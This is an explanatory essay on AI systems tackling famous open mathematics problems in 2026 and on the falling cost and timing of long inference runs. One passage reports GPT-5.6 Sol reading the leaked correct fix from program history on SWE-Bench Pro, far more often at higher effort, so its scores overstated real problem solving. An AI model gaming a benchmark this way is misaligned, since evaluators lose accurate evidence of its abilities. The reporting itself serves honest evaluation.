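Models keep becoming too capable for the tests that evaluators write. Open problems in mathematics are harder to exhaust, and they have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026. Three of those results came from different kinds of long inference: one model reasoning alone, about 10,000 agents working together for nearly four days, and a mathematician working with a model for months.

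### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points lie in a plane. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that many diagonals also have length 1. If the spacing is 1/5, each point well inside the grid is one unit from 12 others, because 3² + 4² = 5². With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs is about

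n^(1 + C / log log n), for some constant C.

The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Its proof shows that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a scaffold to search through proof strategies. It ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

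One success could have been a fluke, so OpenAI measured the success rate at different amounts of test-time compute. With the largest token budget, the model solved the problem in about half of its runs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. At that rate, five independent runs would produce at least one proof 97% of the time. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared an OpenAI curve of this kind with repeated sampling and found that longer reasoning made better use of the compute. For example, if a run succeeds 10% of the time, two independent runs produce at least one proof 19% of the time, so a single run of twice the length makes better use of the compute if it succeeds more than 19% of the time.

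The success rate is for a problem that OpenAI chose after the model had solved it, so the rate is weak evidence of the model's chances on any other problem.

OpenAI didn't state the cost of the run in its announcement. Rybin estimated it from the 120-page summary of the model's chain of thought. He assumed the full text was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens, which would cost $100 at $50 per million. At GPT-5.5 Pro's list price, the run would cost $540. EPRINC (2026), an energy-policy research group, gives 32 hours and roughly $1,000. Rybin's token count and EPRINC's running time don't quite fit, since a model writing 50 tokens per second would produce nearly 6 million in 32 hours. Both cost figures cover only a successful run, not failed attempts or work on the other Erdős problems.

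Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the public GPT-5.5 Pro to find the same disproof. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, the transcript shows that Ma told the model a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. These hints were very little help, but the first was valuable because most people who had worked on the problem believed the conjecture, and the model no longer had to consider whether they were right.

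Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. He told No Priors that the older model, GPT-5.5, could disprove the conjecture with enough scaffolding and compute, and his rough guess was that this would cost $1,000 to $100,000 with a general scaffold. That is between two and a thousand times Rybin's estimates for the new model. On this problem, the two models may therefore differ mainly in price. But hardly anyone would have spent $100,000 on a single Erdős problem without knowing that the conjecture was false.

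The Intrinsic Perspective argues that AI companies should run their older models on the same problem before presenting a discovery as a new ability. This is reasonable, but the older models would need a generous budget for the comparison to be fair.

The problem also suited a system that could spend a long time on an approach that might fail. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Tim Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have required major new ideas, whereas the disproof used known tools to extend Erdős's own construction.

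### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and f any external force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

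OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that a smooth fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its energy stays finite. The problem's official statement accepts a breakdown with an external force. Whether a fluid can break down without one remains open.

OpenAI started the work on 1 September with a model that was still in training. Its staff divided the agents into groups and told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents also spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They proved that flows under these equations can break down with no external force.

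The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a further trained version of the model. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

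| | Messages | Output tokens | Cost at GPT-6 Astra's public price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All other problems | 2.2 million | 170 billion | $8.5 million |
| Total | 4.9 million | 300 billion | $15 million |

Willison (2026) estimated the $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and the other two amounts divide it in proportion to the tokens. The estimate leaves out the text that agents read, which would raise the cost, but OpenAI presumably pays less than its own list price. OpenAI executives told reporters only that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

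If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, which is close to the ordinary speed of one model. A single agent at that speed would have needed about a hundred years to write as much as all of them together. The Euler proof took roughly 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Navier–Stokes needed that many, because the company published success rates with less compute for the unit distance problem but not for this one.

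### The dispute over priority

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an external force, building on an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Scientific American reports. They had checked the proof in Lean but had not yet published it.

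Both sides agree that OpenAI began its proof after hearing news of this work. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it says it realized only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. After finishing its proof, it contacted them and offered a joint announcement. It recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with an external force.

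Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI learned of the approach from his work with Alpöge and then rushed to pursue it. The two had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pushed to leave Alpöge out as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. According to Buckmaster, when he threatened to make their dealings public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* places that exchange in a meeting on 6 September.

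OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. But it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly. However, both its Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's Euler proof use an external force, although OpenAI had assigned agents to every official version of the problem. Stuff reports that the American Mathematical Society described OpenAI's contribution as "the final steps" of the solution.

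The public evidence shows that the rumour influenced where OpenAI spent its money, but not whether the pair's drafts influenced the model. Willison asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now lead someone to spend millions of dollars on inference to find it first. Ma's hint to GPT-5.5 had a similar effect on a much smaller budget.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

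The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It places all of them, apart from a well-understood set, on a single line. If it holds, the number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays very close to a standard estimate Li(x):

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x, for some constant C.

For large x, this means that roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are correct.

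Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to his announcement, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. He published only the code and a four-page note.

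In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians settled the corresponding question long ago in a related setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then came up with tens of steps that astonished him. For example, for a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested linking √X operations called theta lifts in place of Stepanov's repeated zeros. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

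Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, though Konstantin Kakaes's Quanta report, as summarized by Torres, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge's own account is the main evidence of how much he contributed. OpenAI had also tried the Riemann hypothesis in September, as one of the open Millennium problems, and reported no proof. This is only weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered a lot, because OpenAI used a different model and soon moved its agents to Navier–Stokes.

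Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens, agents or dollars the proof took, but the length of the code gives a rough lower limit. Assuming 15 tokens per line, which is a guess, writing the code out once would take about 250 million tokens, or 0.2% of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Finding the argument could have taken any multiple of that.

The result is harder to dismiss as lucky selection than the unit distance disproof. Earlier successes might have come on famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in a remark Mowshowitz quotes.

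### Why proofs suit long runs

Nobody has to read 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, certifies four points:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
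2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one of the independent checkers checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. The code has 175,187 modules. If human referees missed a fatal error in just one of every 10,000 modules, they would miss about 17 errors, any of which could invalidate the proof.

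The ability to check proofs in Lean is a large advantage for very long inference. In most kinds of work, a mistake on the first day can spoil everything that follows, and longer runs are more likely to contain a mistake. With Lean, an agent can check each lemma before building on it. A company can also launch thousands of attempts and discard the failures without asking a mathematician to read them.

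This is much harder in ordinary prose, as Google DeepMind found. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that extra inference greatly improved a Gemini model's answers to olympiad problems before they reached a plateau. Accuracy was much lower on doctoral-level exercises, and the team concluded that more inference alone would not be enough for research. They then built Aletheia, an agent that writes a solution, has a separate verifier look for flaws, and revises it. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the doctoral exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Declining to answer the others saves experts a lot of time, but they still have to find the wrong proofs among the answers it gives.

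Even in mathematics, a formal check depends on stating the problem correctly. The Riemann hypothesis had already been stated in Lean before Alpöge began, but a less famous problem first has to be translated, and a small mistake can turn a hard question into an easy one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a checked proof does not establish whether the result is new or significant, or how much of it came from people.

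### What an unreadable proof costs

A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish the written version of Alpöge's proof. Torres reports that Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

The proof still has some value, because many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. But mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true, partly because the method may work elsewhere. They learned more from the unit distance proof because outside mathematicians could read it. Those mathematicians wrote a paper explaining the argument, and Sawin made the bound explicit. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asks of any AI proof, "has this taught us something new about the problem?" His answer for unit distances was a moderate yes. Nobody can yet answer the question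 fully for the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, perhaps immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to extract the ideas. If Aaronson is right, progress is now limited by explaining proofs rather than finding them, and running more agents to produce proofs would only add to the number left unread.

Credit is also harder to assign. Feng and colleagues point out that authors are responsible for attributing ideas correctly, which formal verification cannot guarantee. Nobody can easily search 17 million lines for an argument that someone else published first. Yet Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean as a timestamp to claim a theorem before they explain it clearly in writing. This rewards them for publishing the code early and gives them less reason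 to hurry with the explanation.

### How often the attempts succeed

We can't tell from famous successes how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

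In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, and must have fully solved a smaller share. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

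| System | Problems | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 open questions solved autonomously | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one attempt each | Minor open problems | Solved, by Rybin's estimate | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's October model | About 4,000 open problems | Solutions or progress on 372 | 9% |

The lists differ too much to compare directly, and "open" does not always mean difficult. Feng and colleagues found that one Erdős problem from 1980 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. Most of the open problems that Aletheia solved were quite elementary.

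A low success rate can still produce an impressive list, since a system that succeeds 0.4% of the time would solve about 16 problems out of 4,000. But each result costs more than it appears to, because the failed attempts cost money too. If OpenAI's ten August results had come from a search with a 9% success rate at $2,000 per problem attempted, each would have cost about $22,000.

Repeating the same short attempts would probably add little. Rybin thinks it more likely that GPT-5.5 Pro can solve about 0.4% of the problems than that it has a 0.4% chance of solving each one. Longer runs might still help, as they did on the unit distance problem, but the October release doesn't include a test of this.

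### Grading results and grading systems

Feng and colleagues proposed a way to grade AI mathematics, partly because only a few experts can judge most new results and exaggerated claims spread easily. They modelled it on the levels for self-driving cars, but it has separate axes for the significance of a result and for the AI's share of the work. They placed their own results on the grid:

| Significance | Mainly human | Human–AI collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
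|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty | – | – | Three Erdős problems |
| 1. Minor novelty | – | – | One Erdős problem |
| 2. Publishable research | Two papers | Two papers | One paper, on constants called eigenweights |
| 3. Major advance | – | – | – |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | – | – | – |

On this grid, the unit distance disproof would be essentially autonomous and probably a major advance. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it was the first AI proof that would likely have appeared in a top mathematics journal if people had found it without AI. The Riemann proof is a landmark that came from collaboration. Navier–Stokes is also a landmark, but its autonomy is harder to grade because the agents found the argument, while OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and passed ideas between groups.

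These grades describe individual results and can't simply be applied to the systems that produced them. Aletheia's autonomous work alone covers grades 0, 1 and 2, and it left most of the 700 Erdős problems unsolved. Its best result shows what it can do at least once, which helps in judging whether a system could ever make a certain discovery. Someone deciding whether to give it a new problem needs to know its success rate and the cost of an attempt.

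DeepMind's older levels of AGI are based on how a system performs on most tasks of a kind, so one landmark result can't establish a level there either. Comparing systems with people is also awkward on open problems. The October model made no progress on about 91% of its list, but no human had solved those problems either, and few mathematicians could make progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime. Under OpenAI's five levels, the model's successes would make it an innovator.

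Feng and colleagues also propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and AI systems produced a result together. If the cards also recorded the tokens used and the number of failed attempts, readers could see whether a grade 3 result came from a $500 run or a $5 million search.

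## What a long run costs and when it pays

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is meant to withstand quantum computers and is a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had missed it in two years of review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

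Whether that was a good price depends partly on what the same work would have cost a year later, because prices for long inference change. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 used roughly $3,000 of computing per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and hardly anyone would pay that much per task now.

### How fast the price falls

The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed recent estimate in September 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a score s and a date t, the price is that of the cheapest system that could reach the score by then:

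c(s, t) = lowest cost per question among systems released by date t that score at least s.

On any one date, this gives a curve of cost against score. New models lower the curve, and in the study the cost of a given score falls by an average of 47% per quarter. At that rate, the same score costs roughly a thirteenth as much after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), and o3's $3,000 puzzle would cost about $18 after two years.

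*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science. In January 2025 a version of o3 could score 75% for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop by Roodman and Bye's calculation. That is about 80-fold per year, six times as fast as their average, so the example is not typical.

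Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 per year on the games and 16 to 19 on mathematics. They fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% per quarter initially and 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. The trend for a 30-cent exam question also may not hold for a $100,000 run.

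Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a large set of benchmark prices and found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. An earlier Epoch AI study, from March 2025, found factors from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark and the score. That study compared prices per million tokens, so it did not account for how many tokens a model needs for an answer.

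*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with their benchmark scores. Prices fell by only about 10% per year when Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half when Zhu compared models of equal ability. A November revision lowered the second figure to 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That result is fragile, because dropping the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the rate by almost as much as the revised estimate itself.

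Roodman tracks the cheapest adequate system at each date and counts everything it uses to answer, while Zhu tracks posted per-token prices across the market. A buyer who promptly switches to each cheaper model should see costs fall at a rate closer to Roodman's, but one who stays with a familiar model may see hardly any fall.

| Estimate | $100,000 run after a quarter | After a year |
|---|---|---|
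| Roodman, average | $53,000 | $7,900 |
| Roodman, newly reached performance, if the initial rate lasted | $34,000 | $1,300 |
| Roodman, performance first reached two years earlier | $68,000 | $21,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | $56,000–67,000 | $10,000–20,000 |
| Zhu, November revision | $88,000 | $60,000 |

### Cheaper abilities and larger bills

Users' bills may not shrink even when the price of a given level of performance falls. Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts a reply by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who used results from FrontierMath to argue that later models reach the same score with much less work. He estimates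 that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Ord and Denain can both be right. Ord is concerned with the newest abilities, which are expensive when they first appear, and Denain with how their price changes afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues report, from the same data, that a fixed level of performance became much cheaper and that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

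Spending at the frontier has risen. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure, including training as well as inference, at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. But if a company quadruples its inference budget in a year while the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, it can buy about 50 times as many answers of last year's quality, or spend the money on problems that nobody could solve last year.

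Zhu finds the same divergence in the prices buyers pay. The quality-adjusted price of a token fell, but reasoning models used so many more tokens that the price per completed task stopped falling. In the November revision, Zhu finds no established decline. A buyer who always wants the newest model shouldn't expect to save much.

Because of the two trends, an expensive demonstration can also be an early sign of what many people will soon be able to afford. Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* treats the trends as a problem for anyone preparing for upcoming abilities. If an ability costs $100,000 to use, few people can afford it today, but on Roodman's average many more will be able to within a year or two.

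### Running now or waiting

If the price is going to fall, a buyer might do better to wait. Let a run cost C today and let its price fall by a share r each quarter. After q quarters, waiting one more saves

r · C · (1 − r)^q

and this pays only if a further quarter's delay costs less. With C at $100,000 and r at 47%, and supposing that each quarter of delay costs $20,000, the choice looks like this:

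| Start | Price of the run | Saved by the last quarter's wait | Price plus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| After 1 quarter | $53,000 | $47,000 | $73,000 |
| After 2 quarters | $28,100 | $24,900 | $68,100 |
| After 3 quarters | $14,900 | $13,200 | $74,900 |
| After 4 quarters | $7,900 | $7,000 | $87,900 |

The buyer should wait for two quarters and then run. The third quarter would save only $13,200 and cost $20,000.

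If delay costs more than $47,000 per quarter, or about $520 a day, the buyer should start at once. One engineer with nothing to do until the answer arrives costs more than that, at $1,200 per working day using METR's rate of $150 an hour. At Zhu's revised rate, waiting a quarter saves only $12,000, so the threshold falls to about $130 a day.

The HAWK attack is an argument for running early. Waiting a year might have saved Anthropic $92,000. But if the US had adopted HAWK as a standard in the meantime, replacing it would have cost far more, and somebody else might have found the attack and kept it secret. The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows that waiting is also a bad idea in a race, because the second proof of a famous theorem is worth much less than the first.

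The average may be a poor guide to any particular problem. Brown told No Priors that the cost of disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture probably falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with every new model, and OpenAI was releasing one every two or three months. At the low end, four releases in a year would cut the cost 10,000-fold. The cost can drop this sharply when a new model is suddenly good at the approach a problem needs, but other problems may see no such drop for years. If no existing system can solve a problem at any budget, it has no current price that could fall. A buyer who spends $100,000 on such a problem can't tell from the failure whether a larger budget would have worked.

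Some costs don't fall with the price of inference. In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If $80,000 of a $100,000 run pays for experiments whose price stays the same, the run will still cost about $81,600 after a year, so waiting saves only about 18%.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's summary raised two further objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may come from subsidy rather than better technology. A commenter called Mira argued that the cost of completing open-ended work includes retries, scaffolds, checks and the person who signs off the result, as well as the thinking, and expected that total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year. Zhu's figures per completed task make this plausible, although they don't include human checking either.

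In June, Brown said OpenAI was discouraging its staff from spending all their time pushing current models to their limits on open problems in mathematics and physics. He thought they should instead build better models, which would do the same things far more cheaply and let outside scientists solve the problems themselves. By September, however, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes.

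### Why the bill is hard to predict

Buyers often don't know what a run costs today, though all of this assumes that they do. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on the same tasks. In the first version, which had nine tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of the comparisons. In the revised version, which has 12 tasks, including work by agents, the share rose to 32%. In the worst case, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost more across all the tasks.

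A cheap model can be expensive to use because its reasoning runs longer, as GLM-5's did in the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 by Yang and colleagues. Testing the models on a few sample questions gives only a rough estimate of the cost, because Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same question varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Someone budgeting for a hundred similar questions can rely on the average, but a single long run may cost much more or less than that.

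Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, notes that Chen and colleagues compared the models at only one reasoning setting each and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs more may also answer better, so a price reversal doesn't show that the buyer made a bad choice.

Most companies now let users choose how much a model reasons, through an effort setting that runs from "none" or "low" up to "max". In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested what users gain from the higher settings. They ran eight models on four benchmarks, two with single questions and two with long agent tasks, and changed only the effort setting.

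Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. On GPQA, the model Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but five questions it had solved at low effort were wrong in all four attempts at medium. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, because it gained five tasks and lost eight.

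These losses may have happened by chance, not because thinking harder made the models worse at those tasks. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and a model that succeeds half the time will often pass one run and fail the next. When they ran each task four times on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would produce. Even so, a user who pays for one expensive run may see it fail at a task that a cheap run would have completed.

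*CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms from images, provides clearer evidence that more effort can hurt. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol model from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by topic, rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on stress in loaded materials. Each topic had only ten trials, so Sol's fall amounts to two trials and could easily be noise. Gemini's drop was measured across all 200 questions.

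The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not improve the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model did more thinking at each step, took about twice as many steps, and had to reread the growing record of its work at every step. Turning reasoning off (the "none" setting) did not reliably save money either. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so "none" cost more than four times as much.

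Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro included the later history of each program, which contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

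They recommend starting at the lowest effort and switching to the highest only if the first answer fails a check. On every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. Counting both attempts, it cut the typical model's cost by 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro and by 41.5% on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models did better, but four also cost more.

The comparison makes this method look a little better than it is, because it gives the model a second attempt and a reliable check of the first, while the model at the highest effort gets one attempt and no check. A buyer with a test suite has such a check, but a buyer who wants a market analysis usually doesn't. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the extra thinking was necessary. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value buyers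 can't judge even after seeing the result.

A buyer considering a $100,000 search could use the same approach, first spending $1,000 to see whether the system makes any progress. The small run won't show where progress would level off, but it costs 1% as much as the large one, and if it succeeds, the buyer saves the other $99,000.

### Time as a cost

Sun and colleagues also put a price on waiting. They add the user's time to the bill:

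full cost = price of the run + w · N / (3600 · v)

where N is the number of tokens the model writes, v is how many it writes per second, and w is an hourly wage. They use $33.54, the American average. At 50 tokens per second, a million tokens take about five and a half hours, so the wait costs $186. The tokens themselves would cost $20 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5.

For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80% of the full cost at every setting compared. Starting at low effort and raising it only after a failure saved 4.8% on the bill alone, but 19.5% with waiting included. The formula overstates the cost of very long runs because nobody spends a whole week at a screen waiting for one to finish. However, Brown told No Priors that waiting a week for an answer is impractical in ordinary work, and that people do best when they exchange ideas with a model quickly.

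Delay matters more when each step of a project depends on the one before. A round of research takes at least as long as the run it depends on, so Brown doubts there will be an overnight intelligence explosion, in which a model repeatedly improves itself and within hours is far beyond human ability at everything. He expects progress to speed up gradually as researchers use AI for more of their work, with the slowest remaining parts limiting the overall pace.

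The obvious reply is that parallel agents shorten the wait. OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours what a single agent would have taken about a century to write. How far this can go depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a fraction f is serial and n agents share the rest perfectly, a standard formula from computing called Amdahl's law gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

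With 10,000 agents and 10% serial work, the speedup is about 10, so a six-month project takes 18 days. With 1% serial work, the speedup is about 99, and the project takes less than two days. Adding more agents hardly helps in either case, because the serial part takes just as long.

Nobody knows what f is for AI research. Training a new model takes time no matter how many agents are available, and so do experiments whose design depends on earlier results. But serial work takes less time on faster chips or with models that need fewer tokens for the same step. Brown's argument is therefore good against a takeoff in one night but much weaker against one that takes a few months. Ten advances, each as hard as Navier–Stokes and each taking 88 hours, would take about 37 days if they had to happen one after another.

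Speed also affects the choice between running and waiting. Suppose a run would take L months on today's model, and a model that arrives in w months will be k times as fast. Waiting produces the answer sooner if

w + L / k < L.

If the new model arrives in three months and is ten times as fast, waiting for it gives an earlier answer for any run longer than about three months and ten days. A six-month run that starts today would finish almost two and a half months after the same run started on the new model. For a 60-hour run like the one on HAWK, waiting three months can't produce an earlier answer. The k in this formula is a gain in speed, so halving the price per token saves customers money but doesn't by itself raise k.

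### Who can afford the largest runs

Ord has observed that, until recently, a can of Coke cost more than using the world's best AI system, so ordinary people could afford it. A rich user could buy more answers but not much better ones. Long inference changes that, because users can now pay more to get a better answer from the same model.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, describes a "quality divide" when reasoning models were new. These models used far more tokens than others and cost 10 to 80 times as much per token, so mainly well-funded organizations could use them heavily. Competition quickly eliminated the higher price per token. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, reasoning tokens went from 83 times the price of ordinary tokens to about half the price of ordinary tokens within two quarters.

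Falling prices turn a difference in wealth into a delay. If the price of a run falls 13-fold per year, someone with a budget B can afford a run that costs C today after

ln(C / B) / ln 13 years.

A university group with $50,000 could then repeat a $6.5 million search like the one on Navier–Stokes after about 1.9 years. At Zhu's revised rate, the wait would be more than nine years. How unequal access will be therefore depends heavily on how fast prices fall, and estimates of that rate differ enough to change the conclusion.

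AI companies have further advantages over their customers. They can run unreleased models, and they don't have to pay their own list prices. A two-year delay also matters more to some users than to others. It makes little difference to a student who wants help with a known theorem. But the first company to run the search for a new drug may get the patent, and a criminal who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it before anyone with a smaller budget knows it exists.

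## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the safety thresholds of AI companies

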